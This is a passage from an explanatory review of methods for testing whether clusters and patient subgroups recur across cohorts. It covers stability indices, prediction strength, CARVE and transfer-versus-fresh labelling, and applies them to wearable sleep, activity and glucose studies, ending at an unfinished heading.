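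Other teams have found different numbers of subtypes. The review *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* lists resting-state studies with two, three and four, and notes that two of these studies reached opposing results on how subtypes relate to symptoms. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* found three subtypes in each of two datasets. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* found six among 801 patients, using brain scores based on a theory of which circuits are disturbed. The studies differ in their patients, features and methods, so they needn't find the same number. But if patients fell into widely separated groups, the studies would probably have agreed more despite these differences.

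### What CARVE adds

Stability is still a sensible minimum requirement, and the biotypes' failure in the leave-one-out test shows how useful a failed test can be. Some users may not need natural groups at all. A counselling service could divide students into short and long sleepers for convenience, as doctors divide patients by blood pressure, but it would still want a similar dividing line next year.

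Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, also regard stability as necessary but not sufficient, partly because very simple clusterings tend to be stable without being informative. Their software therefore adds a second score, which they call generalizability.

In each round, CARVE draws two random subsamples and clusters each one. The stability score is the ARI between the two clusterings, computed on the people in both subsamples. CARVE then trains a classifier, by default a random forest, to predict the first subsample's cluster labels from the features, and uses it to label everyone left out of that subsample. It also clusters those left-out people separately. The generalizability score is the ARI between their two sets of labels. CARVE reports results for the whole clustering, each cluster and each person, so a researcher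 can see which subgroups are doubtful.

Generalizability is a harder test because the people left out play no part in forming the first set of clusters. But it doesn't solve the bell-curve problem. If a classifier learned the cut from 166 people and CARVE compared its labels with a new cut through another 166, the ARI would still be about 0.87.

The benchmarks can't show how often CARVE would find clusters in data that has none, because all six types of simulated data contained five true clusters and the software could choose only from three to seven clusters. CARVE did best on curved shapes. On the hardest crescent-shaped clusters, the clusterings it chose by stability had an average ARI of 1.00 with the true groups, compared with 0.57 for those chosen by the silhouette score. On the hardest round clusters, it had a lower average ARI than Davies-Bouldin, an older index (0.77 against 0.82),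 and found the right number of clusters in fewer datasets (30% against 70%).

### When indices disagree about the number of clusters

The silhouette, Calinski-Harabasz and Davies-Bouldin indices are internal indices, meaning they use only the data and the clustering. All three give better scores to compact clusters that are far apart. The gap statistic, another internal index, compares the spread within clusters with the spread expected in data without clusters.

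These indices often give different values of K. Wycik and colleagues compared them on 5,000 bone-marrow cells that experts had sorted into 14 types. The first three indices gave 7 clusters and the gap statistic gave 15. CARVE gave 10, which matched the expert labels better (an ARI of about 0.8, against 0.62 for 7 clusters and 0.49 for 15), though it still merged some of the rarest types.

Vemuri (2025), in *Deep clustering to identify subgroups of multivariate trajectories in longitudinal biomedical datasets*, also had difficulty choosing the number of clusters, K, in patient data. Four internal indices rarely agreed on K in either of two datasets. One dataset followed 336 people taking GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, and the other followed adolescents as they grew up.

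Agreement between indices can also mislead. In data on mouse stem cells collected at four stages of development, the silhouette, Calinski-Harabasz and Davies-Bouldin indices all indicated two clusters. CARVE's generalizability score indicated four, matching the number of stages, while its stability score did not clearly indicate any number. The three older indices make similar assumptions about the shape of a cluster, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be.

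## How can one test whether the same subgroups recur in different people?

Researchers can test whether subgroups recur by labelling everyone in a new cohort twice, once with the rule from the discovery cohort and once by clustering the new cohort from scratch. Each new person then has the two labels required to calculate the adjusted Rand index (ARI), even though the two cohorts consist of different people.

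### Labelling the new cohort twice

Suppose k-means divided a discovery cohort into short sleepers, centred on 5.5 hours, and long sleepers, centred on 7.5 hours. Ten new students sleep 5.6, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2, 6.7, 7.8, 8.0, 8.1, 8.3 and 8.5 hours on average. The test has three steps:

1. Apply the old rule without changing it. Each student joins the nearer old centre, so the dividing line is 6.5 hours. Four students become short sleepers and six become long sleepers. These are the transferred labels.
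2. Set those labels aside and run k-means on the ten students alone. The new centres are 6.06 and 8.14 hours, so the line moves to 7.1 hours and each group has five students. These are the fresh labels.
3. Compare the two sets of labels. Only the student who sleeps 6.7 hours has switched, and the ARI is 0.60.

Such tests date back to at least 1973. *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2021) mentions one from that year on personality types among first-year college women.

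### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, score the comparison by counting pairs. For each fresh cluster, they calculate the share of its pairs that the old rule also puts together, and then take the lowest share. If fresh cluster j has n_j members,

ps(K) = minimum over j of (pairs in cluster j that the old rule keeps together) / (n_j(n_j - 1)/2).

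In the example, the five fresh short sleepers form 10 pairs. The old rule puts four of the five students in the same group, which keeps 6 of the 10 pairs together, a proportion of 0.6. It puts all five long sleepers in the same group, a proportion of 1. The prediction strength is the lower of the two proportions, 0.6.

Counting pairs avoids having to match old clusters to new ones, and taking the minimum means one unreliable cluster lowers the score. Tibshirani and Walther designed the method for choosing the number of clusters, K. They repeatedly split one dataset in half and pick the largest K with a score above 0.8 or 0.9, but the formula works equally well for two separate cohorts. With two clusters, a score of 0.8 means the old rule assigns about 11% of the worst cluster's members to the other cluster, and 0.9 means about 5%.

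A high score can be hard to reach, as their example with gene data from 85 breast cancer patients shows. An earlier study had described at least four classes of tumour, but with hierarchical clustering the prediction strength was 0.53 for two clusters, 0.42 for three and 0.34 for four.

Prediction strength doesn't correct for chance, so it can be high even when a rare subgroup doesn't recur. In the earlier example of 100 students, both labelings found groups of 95 and 5 but put nobody in the small group both times. The old rule puts all five members of the fresh small group into its large group. Because they stay together, the small group scores 1. The large group scores 0.90, so the prediction strength is 0.90, whereas the ARI was -0.05.

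Data without separate groups can also pass the prediction strength test. When k-means splits each of two samples of 332 people from the same bell curve into two clusters, about 4% of people fall in a different cluster under the other sample's split. These people all come from the same cluster and make up about 8% of it, so the prediction strength is about 0.85.

### Using a classifier to transfer the labels

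Assigning people to the nearest cluster centre is right for k-means but not for every clustering method, so Lange, Braun and colleagues, in *Stability-Based Model Selection*, treat the transfer as a classification problem. They split the data into two halves with no people in common and cluster each half. They then train a classifier to predict the first half's cluster labels and use it to label the second half. Because cluster numbers are arbitrary, they renumber the clusters so that the classifier's labels match the second half's own cluster labels as closely as possible. The instability is the share of people in the second half whose two labels still differ. A follow-up article, *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, interprets this as the risk of misclassifying a new person.

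The classifier should divide people in the same way as the clustering method. Lange and colleagues recommend assigning each person to the nearest centre for k-means and to the most probable cluster for a mixture model. Their example of a poor match uses three concentric rings of points. A method that links neighbouring points can find the rings, but a nearest-centre classifier can't reproduce them because all three have the same centre. A poorly chosen classifier makes real clusters look unstable, but it doesn't make unstable clusters look stable. This problem could affect tools such as CARVE, in which Wycik and colleagues use a random forest by default.

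More clusters leave more room for disagreement, so Lange and colleagues divide the instability by its value for random labels, which is close to 1/2 for two clusters and 4/5 for five. This makes scores comparable across different numbers of clusters, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare subgroups. In the 95/5 example, 10% of labels differ, so the score is about 0.2. Two equal groups in which 20% of labels differ get a worse score, about 0.4, even though they agree far better than chance.

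### What exactly should recur?

Ullmann and colleagues organise these tests into a framework. The researcher first chooses everything on the discovery cohort, including the preprocessing, the clustering method and K, and only then opens the validation cohort. There are two ways to carry the result over. Result-based validation transfers the old clusters to the new people. Method-based validation carries over only the procedure and clusters the new people afresh. The researcher then picks the aspects of the result to check:

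| Aspect | Question for the sleep subgroups | Labels in the new cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Internal properties | Are the average sleep, group sizes and silhouette score similar? | Transferred or fresh |
| Links to other variables | Does the short-sleep group again have more depression? | Transferred or fresh |
| Visual patterns | Does a plot of the students show the same shapes? | Transferred or fresh |
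| Membership | Do the old rule and the fresh clustering group the same students together? | Both |

The right choice depends on how people will use the subgroups. In one of the framework's examples, a breast cancer team transferred its subtypes to a second cohort and checked whether survival differed between the subtypes as it had in the first. The team chose transfer because a doctor would assign a new patient to an existing subtype rather than recluster all patients. Another team tested subgroup membership in patients with spinal pain by comparing transferred labels with labels from a new clustering. The two sets of labels had a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.82.

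Ullmann and colleagues also list ways studies weaken the test. Some use the validation results to choose the method, and others choose it using the full dataset before splitting the data. In both cases, the validation data have influenced the result they are supposed to test. Still others find the original clusters in one half of the data but produce the supposedly independent clustering from both halves together. The two clusterings then share the discovery data, which makes them more likely to agree.

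There is no accepted threshold for success. Slightly worse results in the validation cohort are normal, because researchers usually report the best of several clusterings they tried on the discovery cohort. Ullmann and colleagues consider most published thresholds arbitrary and leave the decision to the researcher's judgement. Wishful thinking can easily sway that judgement, so researchers should at least write down their criterion before they see the new labels.

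### Matching subgroups by their profiles

When teams can't share patient data, they can still compare the profiles of their clusters, such as average sleep and group size. One common method pairs old and new clusters so that the total distance between their centres is as small as possible. If the old centres are 5.5 and 7.5 hours of sleep and the new ones are 7.7 and 5.9, pairing 5.5 with 5.9 and 7.5 with 7.7 gives a total distance of 0.6 hours, compared with 3.8 for the other pairing.

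Hoepel, Oryshkewych and colleagues (2025) looked for the same sleep subgroups in six cohorts of older adults in the US and the Netherlands (*Sleep health profiles across six population-based cohorts*). Each cohort had between 614 and 3,209 people, who answered questions about five aspects of their sleep, including duration and daytime alertness. The researchers fitted the same latent class model to each cohort and matched the classes by similarity measures, sleep patterns and size. "Average" and "poor" sleepers appeared in all six cohorts, "inefficient" sleepers in four and "long, efficient" sleepers in two. Matched classes could still differ greatly in size, as average sleepers made up 43% of one cohort and 77% of another.

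A latent class model assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with its own probability of every answer. This makes it possible to test for measurement invariance, which means that members of the same class have the same answer probabilities in every cohort. Such a test is stricter than comparing profiles by eye. If 80% of "poor sleepers" in one cohort report sleeping less than six hours, but only 50% do in another, the class is defined differently in the two cohorts. Class sizes may differ between cohorts without violating invariance.

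To test invariance, researchers fit one model with equal answer probabilities in both cohorts and another in which they can differ. With two classes and five yes-or-no questions, the second model has 10 extra parameters. For 1,000 people in total, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of 10 × ln(1,000) = 69, so it favors the second model only if that model raises the log-likelihood by more than 34.5. This comparison can easily miss a real difference in a small study and may detect differences too small to matter in a very large one.

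### When a match is too easy

A match between profiles is weak evidence if almost any two cohorts would produce it. Suppose sleep duration in both cohorts follows one bell curve with an average of 6.9 hours and a standard deviation of 1.0. K-means with two clusters will give centres near 6.1 and 7.7 hours in each cohort, and with 332 people per cohort, the matching centres will differ by about seven minutes on average. Each cluster will also contain about half of its cohort. Even measurement invariance can hold without real classes, because two cohorts from the same continuous population should give similar models.

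The same happens with several features that vary together. If people who sleep badly in one respect tend to sleep badly in others, clustering will usually find a group of good sleepers and a group of bad sleepers. One study in Ullmann and colleagues' framework clustered adolescents by smoking, drinking, diet and similar habits, and found the healthiest and unhealthiest clusters again in a second sample. That could also happen if adolescents varied smoothly from healthy to unhealthy, with no distinct groups.

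A match is more convincing if the profile is unusual, for example if a group with short but very regular sleep appears in both cohorts. Ullmann and colleagues also describe a test of whether the old centres do better than random ones. It places random centres in the new data, assigns people to them, and compares the resulting groups with those from the old centres by in-group proportion, the share of a group's members whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same group. Even if the old centres do better, researchers still need a comparison with simulated data without clusters to test whether the groups are separate.

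### Three choices that can decide the answer

Researchers must choose whether to scale new data by the old cohort or the new one. Suppose a later cohort contains two clearly separate groups of 50 students, but everyone sleeps an hour longer than before, so the centres are 6.5 and 8.5 hours instead of 5.5 and 7.5. The old dividing line of 6.5 hours now runs through the middle of the short sleepers and puts about 25 of them with the long sleepers. The ARI between these labels and the ones from clustering the new cohort afresh is 0.24. If the researchers first subtract each cohort's own average, the ARI is 1.

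Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The old scale tests whether the same amounts of sleep still define the groups, which matters to a clinic that wants to apply a fixed rule. The new scale tests whether students still divide into relatively short and relatively long sleepers, and it is less affected if a new device adds an hour to everyone's recorded sleep. Researchers should report both scores and name one in advance as the main result.

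The second choice is whether to keep K or select it again. With K fixed at two, k-means returns two clusters even if the new cohort has one continuous group or five separate ones. Selecting K again can reveal this, but the result also depends on cohort size. For a Gaussian mixture on six features, an extra cluster adds 28 parameters. To lower the BIC, it has to improve the log-likelihood by 0.23 per person in a cohort of 350 and 0.48 in a cohort of 147. The smaller cohort may therefore support fewer clusters only because it is smaller. It makes sense to fix K for the main comparison and report the newly selected K next to it.

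Finally, it matters whether the outcome helped form the clusters. In the discovery cohort, Soley and colleagues report an average silhouette of 0.70 for their network's embeddings and 0.52 for a version trained without depression labels. Training with the labels therefore appears to have made the groups look more separate.

A frozen network can even create the same gap in every cohort. Suppose a network converts standardised sleep duration x into tanh(5x), which pushes most values towards -1 or 1. If x follows a bell curve, about 77% of people end up below -0.9 or above 0.9. The output has two dense clumps although the input has no gap, and the transferred and fresh labels will probably agree well. Researchers should therefore also cluster the original sleep data, or retrain the network on the new cohort, to check that the frozen network didn't create the groups.

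Some tests remain valid even if the outcome was used in the discovery cohort. If the frozen rule separates new students into groups with different rates of depression, this is evidence that the groups are linked to depression, because the new students' questionnaires were not used to build the rule.

### A full test on GLOBEM

Soley and colleagues applied their frozen model to the 2020 and 2021 GLOBEM cohorts, but their ARI of 0.89 doesn't compare transferred with fresh labels. It measures how much the clustering of those later cohorts changed when they left out between 1 and 50 participants at random. The following protocol would test whether the subgroups recur in new students:

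1. Remove repeated people. The 2018 and 2019 cohorts have 373 participations from 350 students. Keep each student's first year. For validation, keep only the 147 students who joined in 2020 or 2021, again using their first year.
2. Choose one 28-day window per student, the minimum number of days with data, the rule for filling gaps and the clustering method. For the main analysis, use sleep features without depression labels. Write down these choices and the criterion for success.
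3. Standardise the discovery data, select K and fit the clusters. Save the averages, standard deviations and cluster rule.
4. Apply the saved rule to the 147 new students to get their transferred labels.
5. Cluster the 147 students afresh with the same method, scaling and K.
6. Print the full table of transferred against fresh labels. Report the ARI, the prediction strength and the Jaccard index of each subgroup, along with the cluster centres in hours and minutes.
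7. Repeat the test with the new cohort's own scaling, a newly selected K, and the outcome-trained network.
8. Simulate perhaps 999 pairs of cohorts without clusters. Fit one bell-shaped distribution to each real cohort, so that the simulated cohorts differ in their averages and correlations as the real ones do. Draw 350 and 147 people and run the whole procedure on each pair.

The simulation matters because high agreement can easily arise by chance. For sleep duration alone, with no shift between the cohorts, data drawn from a single bell curve would give an average ARI of about 0.80. By a rough calculation, the transferred and fresh labels would match perfectly, giving an ARI of 1, in about 8% of the simulated pairs, because the two dividing lines sometimes fall between the same two students. Since 8% is above the usual 5% level, even an ARI of 1 would not rule out a single bell curve.

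Counting the students near the old dividing line is more informative. With an overall standard deviation of one hour, if the students formed a single bell curve, about 16% of them, or 23 of the 147, would fall within 12 minutes of a line at the average. If they instead formed two equal groups whose centres were four within-group standard deviations apart, only about 5%, or 8 students, would be that close. A single bell curve would rarely produce a count as low as 8 by chance. With several features, researchers can measure each student's position along the line between the two old centres and do the same count.

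The sample is too small for some other questions. If 10% of the 147 students switch groups, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is about 0.64, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.49 to 0.80 even if we treat both sets of labels as fixed. Resampling students in both cohorts and repeating the whole procedure would also capture the uncertainty in the clusters themselves. A difference in depression rates between two subgroups of equal size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected.

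A failed test would also be hard to explain, because the later students wore a different Fitbit model and lived through the pandemic. Ullmann and colleagues note that failures in independently collected data are generally hard to explain, although a success in such data is more encouraging. The team could first run the test within the discovery cohort, between the 155 students from 2018 and the 195 who joined in 2019. Both groups wore the same Fitbit model and took part before the pandemic, so neither factor could explain a failure.

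## Have subgroups found in wearable data recurred in later or other cohorts?

Broad subgroups, such as poor sleepers and everyone else, have recurred in several cohorts. Finer subgroups have often changed or disappeared, although nine recurred in two large British cohorts. Most of this evidence comes from comparing cluster profiles between cohorts of similar age, and very little comes from labelling a later cohort twice and comparing the labels.

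### How AttentiveGRUAE forms two subgroups

Among studies of students, Soley and colleagues came closest to testing whether subgroups recur across years with AttentiveGRUAE, a sleep model they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. They built it on the 2018 and 2019 GLOBEM cohorts, applied it to the 2020 and 2021 cohorts, and concluded that its two subgroups are reproducible.

The first part of the network, the encoder, is a gated recurrent unit (GRU). It processes a student's 28 days in order and keeps a running memory, which is a list of numbers. For each day, it computes a candidate for the new memory and a weight z between 0 and 1, and then updates each number:

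new memory = (1 - z) × old memory + z × candidate.

With z = 0.1, the day barely changes the memory. With z = 0.8, it replaces most of it. An attention step then gives some days more weight than others and combines all 28 into the embedding. From the embedding, a decoder tries to rebuild the student's original table of sleep data, while a prediction head estimates her probability of depression. Training minimises

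0.7 × reconstruction error + 1.0 × prediction error.

Soley and colleagues tried five pairs of weights and kept the pair that gave the highest AUC for predicting depression. When reconstruction and prediction conflicted during training, they removed the part of the reconstruction update that worked against prediction. Depression therefore strongly influenced the embeddings before any clustering.

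A Gaussian mixture model then grouped the embeddings. Among solutions with one to nine clusters, the two-cluster solution had the lowest BIC, and solutions with more clusters had small, unstable ones.

### Accuracy and separation in the later cohorts

For the later cohorts, the researchers kept the encoder and the mixture model fixed. They did the same with three simplified versions of the network.

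| Version | AUC, 2018–19 | AUC, 2020–21 | Silhouette, 2018–19 | Silhouette, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Two goals trained in sequence | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| No attention | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| No depression labels | – | – | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The full model's AUC fell by 0.13, to 0.61. Soley and colleagues suggest that students' behaviour changed in the pandemic, which is plausible. The earlier score may also have been too high, because they used the AUC on validation data to choose the weights and to decide when to stop training, and they describe no separate test set within the 2018 and 2019 cohorts. The later AUC has an approximate 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.67, so the model probably retained some ability to rank students.

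The version without attention had an AUC of 0.32, which the researchers interpret as evidence that attention makes the model robust. But a model that had only lost its ability to predict depression would score about 0.5. In a sample of this size, 0.32 is more than five standard errors below chance, and reversing the model's ranking would give 0.68, better than the full model. Either the link between this version's embeddings and depression changed direction, or the calculation contains an error. A real change in direction would be surprising, because short sleep was associated with more depression in all four GLOBEM cohorts.

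The silhouette of 0.63 measures distances between embeddings, and a frozen encoder can create the same gap in every cohort it processes, so the value does not by itself show that the subgroups recurred. Training the network without depression labels lowered the silhouette to 0.32 in the later cohorts. The clear separation in 2020 and 2021 therefore seems to depend on how the encoder was trained and may not exist in the students' sleep.

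The public GLOBEM dataset that Xu and colleagues released comes from one university, so Soley and colleagues' study is a temporal validation, although they describe the cohorts as coming from different institutions and years.

The test also includes some of the same people. Of the 332 later participations, 185 came from students who had taken part in an earlier year. At most 67 of these could have come from students who first joined in 2020 and returned in 2021, so at least 118 came from students in the discovery cohort. Soley and colleagues don't report removing these students. If a student tends to sleep badly and have depression every year, including that student again makes both the prediction and the subgroups look more reproducible than they would be in new students.

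### What the ARI of 0.89 compares

Soley and colleagues took the 332 participants from 2020 and 2021, left out between 1 and 50 at random, and measured how much the clustering changed. Over 200 repetitions, the mean adjusted Rand index (ARI) was 0.89. This is the result most likely to be mistaken for agreement between years.

They must have refitted the mixture model each time, because a fixed rule would give the remaining students the same labels and an ARI of 1. They don't specify which clustering they compared the refitted ones with, but such tests normally use the clustering of the full sample. If so, 0.89 measures how closely the clustering of the later cohorts matches clusterings of most of the same students, without using any clustering of the 2018 and 2019 students.

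For two groups of about equal size, an ARI of 0.89 means that about 3% of students, or roughly nine people, switched groups. Leaving out at most 15% of the sample is a mild test, however. Even with all 50 people left out, an arbitrary split at the average of a single bell curve, which contains no real groups, would give an ARI of about 0.97. The subgroups were therefore somewhat less stable than an arbitrary split.

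Soley and colleagues take the 0.89 to suggest that the subtypes are reproducible even when the data distribution shifts. All the students in the test come from after the shift, so it can't support that conclusion. They report no ARI between transferred and fresh labels.

### A large difference in sleep, a small one in mood

Soley and colleagues compared the discovery cohort's two subgroups on 32 measures. The table gives averages and standard deviations for six of them, with bedtimes converted to clock times. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

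| Measure | Shorter sleep (195 students) | Longer sleep (177 students) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep per night | 372 ± 77 min | 449 ± 59 min | 1.13 |
| First bedtime | 01:36 ± 126 min | 00:47 ± 65 min | -0.49 |
| Sleep efficiency | 92.9 ± 4.9% | 94.5 ± 2.1% | 0.45 |
| Variability of bedtime | 92 ± 79 min | 78 ± 68 min | -0.18 |
| Weekly PHQ-4 | 3.12 ± 0.15 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | -0.12 |
| BDI-II before the study | 14.34 ± 1.74 | 12.42 ± 2.11 | -0.04 |

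The subgroups differ substantially in sleep, by more than an hour a night on average, but they still overlap a great deal. If sleep duration follows a bell curve in each, about 30% of the shorter-sleep group sleep more than 410 minutes, the midpoint between the two averages, and about 25% of the longer-sleep group sleep less than that. The students' average hours of sleep don't show the wide gap that the silhouette of 0.70 suggests.

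The weekly PHQ-4 scores differ by only 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 12. This difference is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

The standard deviations of the questionnaire scores are also hard to believe. If students' PHQ-4 averages varied by only 0.15 points around 3.12, nearly every student would be above the cut-off of 2, but about half of GLOBEM's weekly reports were. This could be because the researchers filled in many missing scores with the same value, but they don't describe doing so.

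At least one of the BDI-II figures must be wrong. The averages differ by 1.92 points and the standard deviations are about 1.9, so Cohen's d should be close to -1, a large difference. The reported value is -0.04, almost no difference. For that to be right, the standard deviation would have to be 48 points on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 63. Other rows have similar problems. For example, the anxiety score in the longer-sleep group is 40.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, which would mean that every member had the same score. The sleep rows are consistent with their effect sizes.

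Soley and colleagues also report a "depressed fraction" of 55% for the shorter-sleep group and 45% for the other. If these are the rates of depression within each group, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 20, and predicting depression from the subgroup would give a balanced accuracy of 0.55. But the two figures add up to 100%, so they could instead be each group's share of the students with depression. In that case the rates would hardly differ, because the shorter-sleep group contains 52% of all students.

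A network trained on depression labels produced subgroups that differ far more in sleep than in depression. The tables give no sleep averages, group sizes or depression rates for the subgroups in 2020 and 2021, so they can't show whether the same profiles returned.

The researchers relate their subgroups to two types of depression from earlier studies, one with too little sleep and one with too much. The match is doubtful, because 449 minutes, or about seven and a half hours, is a normal night's sleep for a student. They also suggest more regular sleep as a first treatment, although bedtime variability differs by only 14 minutes on average.

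Their other claims are more modest. They recommend the subgroups for sorting people by risk, not for diagnosis. They acknowledge that they used only sleep data from a single public dataset, and that the attention weights don't identify causes. The paper also lists a code repository, which should make it easier to find the source of the inconsistent figures.

### Four kinds of sleeper in a study of depression

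In *Sleep and Activity Patterns in Depression From Wearable Data*, Oetzmann, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also call their subgroups reproducible, but for different reasons. They used Fitbit data recorded between 2017 and 2021 from patients with recurrent depression in the UK, Spain and the Netherlands. The sleep analysis covered 490 people and the activity analysis 472. Each observation summarised the week before a questionnaire, so one person could contribute many.

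To choose the number of clusters, the researchers divided the participants into five parts, fitted models with two to ten clusters to four of them, and measured how well each model described the fifth. The fit improved markedly up to four clusters for sleep and three for activity, and more slowly or less consistently after that. The four sleep groups were efficient early sleepers, efficient late sleepers, disrupted sleepers and variable late sleepers.

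This procedure keeps each participant's data on one side of the split, which is a strength. It tests how many Gaussian components are useful for describing new people, but not whether the same groups reappear when researchers cluster those people separately. The final clusters came from a model fitted to all the data.

The second argument for reproducibility is that a Gaussian mixture model produced groups similar to those from a hidden Markov model, which also takes the order of a person's observations into account. This agreement is weak evidence, because both methods used the same observations and assumed bell-shaped clusters.

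Both also assumed that features are uncorrelated within a cluster, which could have created some of the groups. People who fall asleep later usually wake later. If bedtimes and wake times vary together along a continuous range, a model that doesn't allow this correlation within a cluster has to place several clusters along the range. Three of the four groups form such a sequence, with average sleep times of 23:40 to 07:39, 00:47 to 08:25 and 01:22 to 09:33.

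The study had three sites, so the researchers could have run a better test by clustering the British data and looking for the same groups in the Spanish and Dutch data. Their tables show that the final groups were not equally common at each site, with highly active weeks making up 53% of the Dutch observations but only 29% of the British ones. Groups can recur with different sizes, so this difference doesn't count against them, but it is a reason to cluster each site separately. Oetzmann and colleagues call for validation in independent cohorts.

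### Nine daily rhythms in two British cohorts

A much larger study did cluster two cohorts separately. *Circadian rhythm profiles derived from accelerometer measures of the sleep-wake cycle* (Vidil, Meneghel Danilevicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 3,991 people in Whitehall II, a study of British civil servants, and 54,995 in UK Biobank. All were aged 60 or over and wore a movement sensor on the wrist for about a week.

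The researchers calculated 36 measures of sleep, daytime activity, the timing of sleep and activity, and the strength of the daily rhythm. Because many of these are correlated, they used principal component analysis to replace the 36 measures with eight uncorrelated weighted sums, which kept about 86% of the variation in each cohort. They then ran k-means with 4 to 12 clusters, using 5,000 random starts, and chose nine clusters in both cohorts.

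| Profile | Whitehall II | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest rhythm, very active | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Strong rhythm, active, poor sleep | 14.7% | 12.6% |
| Strong rhythm, light activity, good sleep | 15.6% | 17.1% |
| High-intensity activity | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Weak rhythm, late hours | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| Weak rhythm, inactive, good sleep | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| Weak rhythm, inactive, very poor sleep | 9.1% | 9.6% |
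| Weak rhythm, active, restless sleep | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Weakest rhythm, least active | 6.6% | 6.8% |

The similarity is impressive, particularly because the cohorts differed. Women made up 26% of Whitehall II and 54% of UK Biobank. Whitehall II participants wore a GENEActiv sensor on the non-dominant wrist and kept a sleep diary, while UK Biobank participants wore an Axivity sensor on the dominant wrist and kept no diary. Some links with health also recurred. The group with the weakest rhythm had the highest rate of diabetes in both cohorts, at 24% in Whitehall II (13% overall) and 16% in UK Biobank (5.5% overall).

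The matching groups differed in some ways between the cohorts. The group with the weakest rhythm kept late hours only in UK Biobank, and the restless sleepers slept less, and less efficiently, only in Whitehall II. Women were also slightly overrepresented in the weakest-rhythm group in Whitehall II (30%, against 26% of the cohort) but underrepresented in UK Biobank (40%, against 54%).

It is also less surprising than it seems that both cohorts had nine clusters, because the same team chose the number each time, partly by judgement. Vidil and colleagues report that the statistical criteria differed little between numbers of clusters, so they also considered which solution was easiest to interpret. They required at least 200 people per cluster, which is 5% of Whitehall II but only 0.4% of UK Biobank, and UK Biobank could have supported many more clusters under that rule.

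The way sleep, activity and timing vary together in older British adults recurred with some certainty, but the match does not establish that there are nine separate kinds of people. The 36 measures were correlated in similar ways in both cohorts, and k-means will divide two large, similar clouds of data in similar places even if neither has any gaps.

The researchers matched the Whitehall II and UK Biobank clusters by their average profiles, which can look alike even when many individuals would change groups. A more precise comparison would assign each UK Biobank participant a second label, based on the nearest Whitehall II cluster centre, and check whether the two labels agree. The study also provides little evidence about whether the clusters hold up over time, because the cohorts wore the sensors only a few years apart at most, Whitehall II in 2012–2013 and UK Biobank in 2013–2015.

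### Glucose patterns over 18 years

Data from glucose sensors allowed a test over a much longer period. People with diabetes wear these sensors under the skin, and the sensors typically record a value every five minutes. Lobo (2026), in *Identification and external validation of the sets of … CGM motifs*, looked for a limited set of typical curves, called motifs, that could represent almost any stretch of glucose data. He derived the motifs from six studies and applied them unchanged to 21 others, with 3,455 people and 289,592 days of data. The 27 studies took place between 2006 and 2023.

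The main result is the share of curves that matched no motif, which for 24-hour curves was 1.35% in held-out data from the original studies and 1.47% in the 21 new studies. For 4-hour curves, it rose from 1.05% to 1.61%. Twelve of the new studies ran almost entirely before or after the original six, and most of their medical centres were different. Some new studies included young children, pregnant women or people without diabetes, none of whom were in the original data.

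This is a well-designed test of whether an old set of patterns still covers new data, and hardly any wearable study has done something similar over so many years. It does not test whether patient subgroups recur, because a motif describes a day or part of a day, and the same person can match many different motifs in a month. With 494 motifs for 24-hour curves, it is also less surprising that most days resemble one of them.

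Coverage could be high even if the patterns had changed considerably. For example, a curve with a steep evening peak could account for 10% of days in the old studies and 1% in the new ones. Every day could still match a motif, and the unclassified share would stay the same. To test recurrence, Lobo would have to derive a second set of motifs from the new studies and compare it with the first, or at least compare how often each motif occurs in the old and new studies.

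The share of unclassified curves also depends on how close a match has to be. With the loosest setting Lobo tried, 106 motifs were enough to classify all but 0.22% of 4-hour curves. He chose a stricter setting that left about 1% unclassified. About a quarter of the days in the new studies came from people without diabetes. Their glucose varies less, so their days are probably easier to match, which could hide a worse result in people with diabetes. Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, funded the work and pays royalties to Lobo, although the company had no say in the analysis.

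### Broad sleep profiles in questionnaires

Questionnaire studies are a useful comparison because more of them than wearable studies have looked for the same subgroups in several cohorts. Hoepel and colleagues analysed six cohorts of older adults and found four sleep profiles, but only two, average and poor sleepers, appeared in all six. Poor sleepers made up 9% to 20% of each cohort. They slept little, rated their sleep as bad and were often sleepy during the day.

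The link with depression also recurred. In all six cohorts, depressive symptoms three years later were 1.4 to 2.8 times as high among poor sleepers as among average sleepers, a much clearer difference than the one between the GLOBEM subgroups. Part of this difference may arise because both the sleep profile and the symptoms are self-reported, and depression questionnaires usually include a question about sleep. Someone who tends to answer negatively will score badly on both. A wearable avoids this problem because it measures sleep without asking the wearer, but it may also miss the dissatisfaction that makes poor sleep relevant to depression.

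*Multidimensional self-reported sleep health, cognitive decline, and risk of all-cause dementia* found three sleep profiles in each of two samples. The profiles were similar across the samples and resembled the team's earlier results. Average sleepers made up 68% of the first sample and 56% of the second, while poor sleepers made up 12% and 8%.

In the first sample, a four-cluster model fitted about as well as a three-cluster model. It kept three similar groups and added a fourth with 98 people, or 1.2% of the sample. This group had a Jaccard index of only 0.39 in the stability test, far below 0.6, the level under which Hennig distrusts a subgroup. The researchers had decided in advance that every cluster should contain at least 5% of people, so they dropped it.

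### Why coarse subgroups recur more easily

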